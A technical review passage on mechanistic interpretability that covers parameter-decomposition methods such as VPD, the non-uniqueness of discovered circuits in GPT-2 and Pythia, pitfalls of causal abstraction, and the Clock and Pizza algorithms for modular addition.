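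These components add up to the network's weights, and for each input we can delete all but one of them and always get the right output. But we could invent all of them without looking inside the network, except the last, which only makes up the difference between the sum of the others and the network's weights. They form a lookup table of the training data, and we can't use them to predict what the network would do with a new input.

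The lookup table fails as soon as some of the other components stay on. If we process x with θ_x plus half of θ_y and a third of θ_z, we have no reason to expect the right output. To pass this test, a component must not change the output on any input that doesn't need it.

The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of components explains the model's output on one input, and another set explains its output on a second. A network containing both sets should give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could in principle start by explaining the outputs on single inputs, combine those explanations into an account of a behavior such as closing brackets, and continue until they had covered the whole model.

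The requirement also covers components that cancel each other out, like the pair of opposing neurons in the first section. Deleting only one of them changes the output, so both count as needed.

Some evidence suggests that the requirement works as intended. Transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a larger set of rarely active units, tend to split general features into narrower ones when researchers give them more units. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, their method used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all their units.

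### Adding an adversary

Random strengths test typical combinations, so they can miss a rare combination that does great damage. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without protection against such cases, they could find combinations that made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an optimiser that adjusts the numbers r to make the error as large as possible. The full objective is

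L = β₁L_adv + β₂L_rand + β₃L_few + β₄L_freq + β₅L_rest

where the β's set the weight of each penalty. The penalties are

L_adv = max over r of D(f(x|W), f(x|W′(r)))

L_rand = D(f(x|W), f(x|W′(r))), with r random

L_few = average over t of Σ_c g_{t,c}^p

L_freq = average over t of Σ_c g_{t,c}^p · log₂(1 + Σ_s g_{s,c}^p)

L_rest = average of the squared entries of Δ

D is the KL divergence averaged over a batch of texts, f(x|W) is the model's output on text x with weights W, and W′(r) is the weights after each subcomponent is multiplied by its strength m. The indices t and s run over the token positions in the batch, and c runs over the subcomponents of all the matrices.

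The matrix Δ is an original matrix minus the sum of its subcomponents, so adding it to that sum gives the original matrix exactly. Its causal importance is 0 by definition, so the adversary can remove it too, and L_rest keeps it small. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A causal importance of 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01 at p = 2 but about 0.4 at p = 0.4, so by the end L_few roughly counts the subcomponents in use.

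L_freq is the penalty on frequent use that favoured 64 circuits over eight merged components in the previous section. Bushnaq and colleagues justify it partly with information theory. Errors in a subcomponent do more harm the more often the network uses it, so a frequently used subcomponent has to be stored more precisely, and the number of bits this takes grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. They also had a practical reason, since in some decompositions a subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along v and another when it pointed the opposite way.

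A test with a completely free adversary would be too strict, because the adversary could exploit interference as described in the previous section. If 1,000 inactive circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to a number at random, their total is typically about 0.3 in size, but it rises to about 5 if the adversary deletes the negative ones. When testing a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary choose one r per subcomponent for a whole batch of texts. The interference differs from text to text, so the adversary can't tune its choice to any one text.

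### The first language model split this way

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights that they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Only about 10,000 of the subcomponents ended up in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token position.

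The decomposition isn't much more compact than the original weights. Each subcomponent takes 1,536 or 3,840 numbers to specify, depending on the matrix, so 10,000 of them take between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million for the matrices themselves. The decomposition is much more compact for individual inputs, where 205 subcomponents take at most about 800,000 numbers.

To check how well the parts reproduce the model, Bushnaq and colleagues measured its loss on new text with different subcomponents switched on, leaving out Δ. They also calculated the share of the original training after which the model had reached the same loss, which they call the pretraining compute recovered:

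| What stays on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed subcomponents, and the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Even a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.72 amounts to losing almost a fifth of the training, because a model improves so slowly late in training. With only the needed subcomponents, the model performs as it did after about a tenth of its training, so the supposedly unneeded parts do contribute something. Still, this compares well with the only similar figure Bushnaq and colleagues could find. When other researchers replaced the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, they recovered the equivalent of 10% of its training, though the models are too different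 for a close comparison.

The results against the adversary are much worse. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So the third requirement holds for typical removals but fails badly for the worst ones. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, but they don't know how much is necessary. They suggest asking whether a researcher would ever make the harmful combinations of removals in practice.

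Many of the subcomponents have a recognisable role. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another to line breaks. Bushnaq and colleagues also gave a language model several texts, all but one of which activated the same subcomponent, and asked it to pick the odd one out. After they excluded causal importances below 0.1, the model did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with the units of ordinary transcoders.

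In the second layer, every query and key subcomponent spans more than one attention head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both used on almost every token, together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Describing the layer head by head would split this behaviour into several parts.

The number of subcomponents needed to explain a prediction can depend heavily on the test. For example, after the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547, and removing two MLP subcomponents lowers this to 0.046. When everything else is deleted at once, 14 subcomponents are enough to predict the bracket, but the same 14 fail completely when an adversary chooses what to remove. For the similar prediction after "< u", a set chosen to withstand an adversary had 162 subcomponents.

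When each method used its standard training, replacing the MLP layers with transcoders raised the loss more than VPD did for the same number of active parts. VPD lost this advantage when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does. But those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some that had learned from the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested the same way, but by about 3 when each layer received inputs containing errors from the layers before it. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors, while VPD's subcomponents stayed closer to what the model itself does.

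### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a real part of the model, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. They took one of them, u vᵀ, and replaced its output direction so that it would promote the letter "o". The new matrix is

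W′ = W − (u + αê)vᵀ

where ê is the direction that raises the score of "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's reading v·x happens to be negative when it matters. As intended, the edited model tends to complete emoticons as the surprised face ":o".

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the manual edit with LoRA adapters trained to do the same thing while changing the surrounding text as little as possible. An adapter trained on only 10 examples disturbed the 20 tokens on either side of the emoticon less than the manual edit did, but it disturbed other text more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both measures, even though Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a case that favoured the edit, since the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

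However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the decomposition. The adapters were trained on places in the text where the chosen subcomponent had high causal importance, so the decomposition had already located the emoticons used to train them. The decomposition may be mainly useful for editing behaviours for which nobody has labelled examples.

### Splitting only part of the model

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, adapted VPD to find only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs. Running VPD on those inputs alone doesn't work well because they cover only some of the directions that the model's activations can take. In the other directions the subcomponents can be anything, so removing one can have unpredictable effects on other text.

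Their method, published in July 2026, therefore trains on the chosen inputs and ordinary text together. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can remove Δ, so the subcomponents must reproduce the output without it. On ordinary text, Δ stays fully on and accounts for every mechanism the chosen inputs never use. Any subcomponent the model needs on ordinary text still incurs a penalty, which discourages putting unrelated computations into the subcomponents.

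Vigouroux and Sharkey used it to extract the parts of the four-layer model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

Vigouroux and Sharkey then turned to a 12-layer model with 85 million weights, not counting the token embeddings. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had learned both abbreviations. The method found 248 subcomponents for the two phrases. Removing the ones specific to one phrase erased its abbreviation, while the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed "import numpy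 as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not prepared the subcomponents for a swap, and these were the only two pairs they tried, so this is the best evidence so far that the method can find parts with separable functions. But short memorised phrases are an easy case, and the subcomponents describe only what the model does on inputs like the chosen ones.

### Splitting gradients instead of weights

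Other researchers have looked for directions in parameter space without requiring them to add up to the weights. The method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, called L3D, takes the output on one input, compares it with the output on another, randomly chosen input, and calculates the gradient of the difference with respect to all the weights. It then learns a set of low-rank directions, a few of which are enough to approximate each of these gradients:

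∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

V_in measures how much of each direction the gradient contains, Λ keeps only the largest amounts, and V_out turns these back into a gradient.

In a toy model that squeezes five features into two dimensions, L3D found one direction in weight space for each feature. The reconstructed gradients had a 19% error, which came from interference between the features. Moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for one feature. The method also produced preliminary results for a real transformer and an image network.

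L3D describes which small weight changes would alter the output, while VPD describes which parts of the weights produce the current output. In the example of the ReLU neuron that receives −1, the gradient is zero, so L3D would miss a component that keeps the neuron off. L3D's directions are closer to the Jacobian discussed earlier for fine-tuning, and they may be better for describing what training changes than what a model contains.

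### Weights or activations first?

Most research on features looks for directions in a model's activations. Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that features are the wrong basic unit because nobody has defined them satisfactorily. Sharkey proposes using mechanisms instead, and defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. Researchers would then explain a network's representations in terms of its computations.

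Suppose a model stores the time of day as an angle, like the hour hand of a 24-hour clock. Adding three hours is then a 45-degree rotation, a single mechanism of rank two. A method that looks for separate features might list one for each time of day, without explaining why the features form a circle. According to Sharkey, they form a circle because the rotation has to work on all of them.

In a comment on the essay, Adam Shai objected that the argument would sound just as convincing with "activation" in place of "parameter", since one could also define mechanisms as circuits of activation features. Sharkey replied that parameter decomposition keeps most earlier ideas and isn't yet a new paradigm, but should make terms such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

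Shai is right that a definition of "feature" doesn't by itself favour weights. Sharkey's better argument is that components must add up to weights that are already fixed, whereas researchers can add as many activation features as they like. But the lookup table meets that condition too. The requirement that the other components can be removed in any combination rules it out, but VPD does not yet fully meet that requirement.

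A matrix can be split in many ways, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use the model's activations to choose among them. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a set of activation features and an equal number of rank-one weight components, and switches each component on only when its feature is active. The active components have to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output, which makes the method easier to apply to large models.

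Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models. They had a language model pick the odd one out of five texts (chance is 20%). On components from Qwen-3-8B, the largest of the three models, the language model was right 57% of the time with ASPD and 22% with VPD. They also removed the components that most affected a chosen feature. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components, while with VPD it was no more concentrated than with random components.

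These results suggest that VPD may not work on large models as it stands, though they come from the developers of a rival method. They don't show that ASPD finds the model's mechanisms. ASPD drops two of the four requirements: that the components add up to the weights, and that any combination of unneeded ones can be removed. Cao and colleagues left these requirements out because including them had mixed or negative effects on the test scores. But a lookup table could also consist of easily interpreted components, so those scores can't replace the requirements. The edits are better evidence because they involved removing components from the actual weights and observing what changed.

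### Are there mechanisms to find?

The most obvious objection to parameter decomposition is that it has been tried only on small models. VPD requires a second network, a transformer, to predict causal importance. Its published dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its layers alone, six times as many as in the entire model it helps to explain. Nobody has explained how this network makes its predictions, although researchers can check them by removing subcomponents. Targeted decomposition requires less compute, but the largest model it has been applied to is about the size of the smallest GPT-2.

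A deeper problem, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, is that they have no general measure of how simple a computation is, so they use rank and frequency of use as stand-ins. A short list of the weights in use may not give a short description of what they compute, because subcomponents can interact. For example, if two of them feed the same ReLU neuron, the effect of one depends on the other. An early analysis suggests that these interactions may be simpler than they could be, but it is far from conclusive.

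A trained network may also have no single correct set of mechanisms. If it had one, repeated runs of a good method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD twice with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from the other run. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions. For the complete rank-one matrices it was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way reached 0.81. The two VPD runs found some of the same structure but divided it differently.

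Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this disagreement matters. They think there may be many equally good and correct decompositions, and they care more about faithfulness than uniqueness. Poor optimisation could also explain some of the disagreement. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their targeted method twice on the numpy and pandas phrases, the results were much more alike, especially in the input directions. The decomposition may be better determined for a narrow task than for a whole model.

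Some ambiguity would remain even with better optimisation, because networks sometimes have several mechanisms that can do the same job. Suppose mechanisms A and B can each produce the right output alone. We can then label either one as needed and remove the other, wholly or partly, without changing the output. The four requirements allow both descriptions, and don't favour either if A and B are equally simple.

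## Does a behaviour have one circuit or many?

Like parameter decomposition, the more common method of finding circuits can have several equally good answers. It searches a model's graph for a small set of edges that is enough to produce one behaviour. Most studies report a single set and call it the circuit for that behaviour, but a second search may find a very different set that works just as well.

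### How circuit discovery works

The standard test case is indirect object identification, which Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", who received the drink. Wang's group worked out by hand how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

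Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. The graph they usually search gives each attention head separate inputs for its query, key and value, and has about 32,500 edges in GPT-2 small. The number of possible subgraphs has nearly 9,800 digits, so nobody can try them all. Most methods estimate how much each edge matters by activation patching, which replaces activations from the original text with those from a corrupted version, such as one with different names.

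ACDC, a method from 2023, starts at the output and works backwards, testing one edge at a time. It replaces the edge's value with the one from the corrupted run. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge for the rest of the search. The result can depend on the order of the tests. Suppose either of two edges can deliver the name "Mary". ACDC removes whichever it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the other.

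Edge attribution patching is faster because it uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did in their study of fine-tuning. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

(corrupted output of u − original output of u) · (gradient of the answer's score with respect to v's input)

Because the method scores each edge separately, the edges it keeps may not join up into a working path. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared a refined version with ACDC on a copying task, using the same number of edges for both. In models with at least 160 million weights, the refined version's circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79 to 99%.

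Edge Pruning and DiscoGP choose all the edges together. They give each edge an adjustable score that determines whether it stays, then use gradient descent to find scores that preserve the behaviour with few edges. Edge Pruning replaces the removed edges with values from corrupted or average inputs, which can still carry a good deal of information, for example about the layout of the sentence. DiscoGP replaces them with zeros, so its subgraphs, which its developers call sheaves, have to work entirely on their own.

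### Two subgraphs with almost no overlap

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed DiscoGP so that it would look for alternatives. Their objective is

L = L_fidelity + λ_s·L_sparsity + λ_c·L_complete + λ_o·L_overlap

The λ's set the weight of each penalty. The first three terms penalise wrong answers, the number of edges, and any ability that remains in the model after the subgraph is removed. Chen and colleagues added the fourth, which penalises edges that an earlier search already chose.

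Two subgraphs found in GPT-2, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289, each gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt when run alone. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their 2,351 combined edges. On eight other tests, most of them about grammar, the paired subgraphs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0% and had accuracies of 91% to 100%.

Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. Two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 edges would share about 46, though, and the two subgraphs for the names task share about twice that many. They are still very different, even though they give the same answers.

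They then ran 20 searches with the overlap penalty. The subgraphs averaged about 930 edges and were right 99.6% of the time. Together they used 7,382 edges, of which only 11 appeared in every subgraph. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 edges appeared in every subgraph.

The small number of shared edges makes the subgraphs seem less alike than they are, because the intersection can only shrink as researchers add searches. Twenty random sets of the same size would almost certainly have no edge in common and would together cover about 14,300 edges. Apart from their 11 shared edges, the subgraphs had little in common, but those 11 alone still produced the right name more than 90% of the time.

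Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found another kind of redundancy in GPT-2, where backup heads do little until someone ablates the main name mover heads, and then take over their function. Chen and colleagues argue that their subgraphs are different because all of them are active when the model runs normally. Their tests don't establish this, because running one subgraph alone means switching off about 96% of the model's edges, a far bigger disruption than the one that activates backup heads.

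Their own results are also evidence against two complete mechanisms running side by side. Removing the first subgraph from GPT-2 leaves 93% of the second in place, but the model then chooses the right name only 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 96 edges that the two subgraphs share may matter most, since removing the first subgraph removes them too.

### A circuit with three edges

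Chen and colleagues searched the 11 shared edges for the smallest set that still worked. They found three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the value input of one head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output. This subgraph chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

The three-edge circuit probably does this by a shortcut. Nothing reaches the head's query or key, so its attention can't depend on the words. It averages over the text, in which "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that in the full model this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. It would therefore lower the score of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary", and give the right answer without using the order of the names or the verb. The shortcut would fail if the text mentioned Mary a second time. If this is right, we can learn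 something true about GPT-2's weights from the circuit, but very little about how GPT-2 normally does the task.

The full model doesn't depend on the three-edge path. Removing any one of its edges breaks the path, but when Chen and colleagues did this in the otherwise intact model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered accuracy to between 31.3% and 31.6%, and removing all three lowered it to 31.2%. The drop must therefore come from breaking other routes that use these edges. Accuracy below 50% means that the damaged model usually prefers the wrong name.

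When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges from the search at once, DiscoGP could no longer find a subgraph with an accuracy above 80%. It succeeded after they split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names, and they concluded that no component is essential. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. In the group that includes the example above, the right answer is always the name that appears first, so a subgraph could succeed by choosing a name by its position.

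### Why so many subgraphs give the right answer

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a counting argument. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the lead of "Mary" over "John". Two edges that add 0.5 and 0.2 then have the same total effect as two others that add 0.4 and 0.3. Thousands of edges can be combined in so many ways that some combinations must have nearly the same total effect.

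To make this precise, let s_e be a list of what edge e contributes to each of D output numbers, such as the lead of the right name on each of D prompts. The total effect of a subgraph C is

S(C) = Σ s_e, summed over the edges e in C

If there are D output numbers and each can take K distinguishable values, there are K^D possible results. When there are more subgraphs of a given size than possible results, at least two must give the same result to within the chosen precision. A small difference in the outputs doesn't change the answer as long as the right name scores far enough above the others.

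There are about 10¹⁹³⁷ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2's 32,500 edges. If each prompt has K = 100 possible results, 900 prompts allow only 10¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations, so some subgraphs must match on all 900 prompts. But these subgraphs could differ by just a few edges. Under a further condition, the theorem guarantees a matching pair with little overlap, but at this size and precision it guarantees an overlap as low as 4.1% only for six prompts or fewer. The experiments show that such pairs can exist for many more prompts, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

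The argument also rests on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the effects of edges add up, but in a chain like the three-edge circuit, an edge contributes nothing once the one before it is removed. The second is that both subgraphs are close to the full model, which Chen and colleagues assume without deriving it. The counting shows only that the two subgraphs agree with each other.

If the argument is roughly right, fewer subgraphs should qualify when they have to match more of the model's output. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible next tokens, so if all their scores had to match, even one prompt would have far more possible results than there are subgraphs. An experiment in the same paper is consistent with this prediction. When Edge Pruning only required circuits to give the right answer, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. When it required them to match the full model's probabilities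 for every token, the minimum overlap rose to 0.34, and 226 of the 787 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 35 of 644 before. On a task about documenting Python code, the same change raised the minimum overlap from 0.109 to 0.344.

Chen and colleagues think the stricter target makes the search keep edges unrelated to the task, so the circuits look more stable than they are. That may be part of the explanation, since these circuits were about 55% larger. But two subgraphs that both rank "Mary" above "John" may score every other word differently, and so compute different functions. Some of the variety among circuits therefore comes from using a target that constrains so little of the output. Even with the stricter target, though, the least similar circuits shared only about a third of their edges.

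### Do different edges mean different computations?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and a copying task. The model reads five words, then a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The task stayed the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture. They ran three ACDC searches for each model on each of these five word sets, which gave 75 circuits.

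The circuits varied with word frequency, but they varied almost as much between searches in the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Edges that appeared in only one band were not specialised for that band. Adding them to the edges found in all five conditions raised the largest model's accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others.

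The circuits relied mostly on edges they had in common. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing with only the edges found in all five. The shared edges included the induction circuit, the known copying mechanism. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern of an induction head belonged to the core found in every condition.

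A test like this is only convincing if it can also detect real differences, so the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling memorised pairs. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for each rule. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and worked equally well on each other's data. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

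So a difference in edges is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. Finer differences are still possible, because the study keeps or removes each edge at all text positions at once and doesn't examine features inside a head or layer. The comparison also depends on whether one counts edges or nodes. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each chosen node, and doing so raised the accuracy of the shared core by 0.22 to 0.85. The subgraphs in GPT-2 likewise shared far more nodes than edges, so they mostly connect the same parts in different ways.

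### Trying every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can only sample the possible circuits in a large model, so Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check all of them. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried both of the usual ways to explain a network. When they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, they found many subgraphs that computed XOR perfectly, and many ways to read a single subgraph as a series of logic gates. When they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, each in several places.

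Part of the reason is that the network has only four possible inputs. If they produce four different patterns in a hidden layer, there are 14 ways to label the patterns 0 or 1 using both labels. Each labelling makes the layer appear to compute a different logic gate. A valid reading must also match the steps from one layer to the next, which excludes many labellings, but several can remain.

Language models have far more inputs than the tiny networks, so fewer different circuits should fit the same behaviour. But they also have many more parts that could make up a circuit, which could allow more of them. The results from the tiny networks prove that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't establish how many explanations a language model has.

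### Does the search find circuits or construct them?

A search through enough subgraphs will find one that fits almost any small set of answers. If subgraphs of 1,000 edges answered 200 two-choice questions at random, about one in 10⁶⁰ would get them all right, so 10¹⁹³⁷ subgraphs would include about 10¹⁸⁷⁷ with perfect scores. Most of these would fail on new questions, so researchers test circuits on prompts that the search didn't use.

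Even if a circuit works on new data, that doesn't prove training put it there. In 2020, Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues took a large image network with random weights and learned only which weights to keep. The part they kept classified images about as well as a smaller network trained in the normal way, so choosing the parts can itself be a form of training. Their search had far more freedom than a search over GPT-2's 32,500 edges, so the result doesn't show that circuits in language models arise this way. One could test whether they do by running the edge search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

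Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the problem to a brain-imaging experiment. In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which made many comparisons without correcting for chance, found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotions. The paper points out that several interpretability methods, including some that use causal interventions, likewise give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

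The clearest example involves causal abstraction, a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a common language for interpretability that should help researchers avoid "just-so" stories. Suppose the task is to decide whether two pairs of numbers match, meaning that both pairs contain equal numbers or both contain unequal numbers. An algorithm might first compute a variable V, which records whether the numbers in the first pair are equal. To test whether a network does this, researchers need a map from V to the part of the network's activations that holds it.

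They then run the network on 3, 3, 5, 5, where both pairs are equal and the answer is yes, and replace the part that supposedly holds V with the value it takes on an input whose first pair is 1, 2. If the map is right, the answer should change to no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations of the activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this limit, any network can be mapped to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs lead to different hidden states and that each possible output has a hidden state that produces it. Roughly, a complicated enough map can recover the input from the hidden state, run the algorithm itself, and convert the result into a hidden state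 that produces the required output.

This also happens in practice. With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues scored 100% on the indirect object task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A perfect score is therefore meaningless unless we know how complex the map was. In Pythia models, simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity needed does reflect something about what the network learned. But linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

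### Does it matter if there are many?

One reply is that redundancy is a real property of the network. If either of two routes can deliver a name, a circuit containing only one of them is incomplete. A description that includes both and explains how they interact might still be unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, so how well an explanation fits is a matter of fact. Several explanations could still fit equally well.

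Real redundancy is also hard to distinguish from an unreliable search. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence that searches are unstable and that different subgraphs can perform equally well, but they don't claim to have shown that the model itself has several independent routes. Showing this would require disabling different circuits in the full model and testing what the others can still do.

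Another reply is that the usual tests are too easy. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tested whether six published circuits preserved the behaviour, contained all of it and had no unnecessary parts. Circuits built into a model by hand met these standards, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* shows in a toy network how stricter tests can narrow the choice of circuit. Several subgraphs got perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only tests on the rest of the network separated them. These measured whether the rest could produce the behaviour without the subgraph, and whether corrupting the rest would destroy the behaviour. One set of nodes then scored best, but different sets of edges between those nodes still tied. Parameter decomposition uses an even stricter test, requiring that the unneeded parts can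 be removed in any combination. Training a model to have few nonzero weights also helps, because it leaves fewer edges to choose from.

A third group of researchers doubts that explanations have to be unique. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Nanda and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving practical problems. One of several equivalent circuits may be enough to predict a model's answers, but someone who deletes a circuit to remove a dangerous ability needs to know whether another part of the model can still provide it.

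The essay *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that we don't know what a circuit is, though all these replies assume we do. Its pseudonymous author began with a Darwinian picture in which circuits compete during training and gradient descent selects among them. But the picture's predictions changed greatly depending on what counted as a circuit. The author now thinks that the main problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, and that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of.

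The essay's partial answer is to look for parts that training selects together, which survive or disappear as a group. This criterion wouldn't depend on a particular ablation or a threshold for keeping edges. It would also mean that a model's final weights might not determine its circuits, because two models with identical weights could have reached those weights through different training paths.

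## Does the input–output function settle which algorithm a network runs?

If researchers can't agree on which edges make up a circuit, they could study the function instead, and there are good reasons to. Users and developers mostly care about what a model does. Rescaling, reordering or duplicating neurons doesn't change the function, so a description of it doesn't depend on how the network's weights are arranged. We can also compare functions across different architectures, where there are no neurons or edges to match up. If two models use the same tokens, we can give both the same text and calculate the KL divergence between their predictions. And in Shenfeld and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, changes in a classifier's outputs predicted forgetting much better than changes in its weights did.

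The essay *Are we Making Interpretability Hard for Ourselves?* adds that the weights already give us an exact formula for the function, and criticizes mechanistic interpretability for rarely inspecting that formula directly. But if the function is all we need, we should be able to work out from it which algorithm a network runs, or the choice of algorithm shouldn't matter. Small networks that do arithmetic are a good place to test this.

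### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

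They worked out the algorithm from the weights and activations. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. (On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1.) It then multiplies coordinates in order to add the angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the right answer. The network uses five circles with different values of k. Their scores add up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

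The evidence for this is unusually good. A sum of five such cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits, and replacing the logits with this sum lowered the loss on new pairs. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that some similar networks use a different algorithm. They call the first algorithm Clock and the second Pizza. Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the positions of the two numbers being added. On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 1, 10 + 3 and 4 + 9 all make 1. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is near the edge of the circle, in the direction the hour hand points at half past twelve. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is in the same direction, but only about a quarter of the way out from the centre.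 The midpoint between 4 and 9 is on the opposite side of the centre.

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Clock needs multiplication, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the attention heads.

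For one circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

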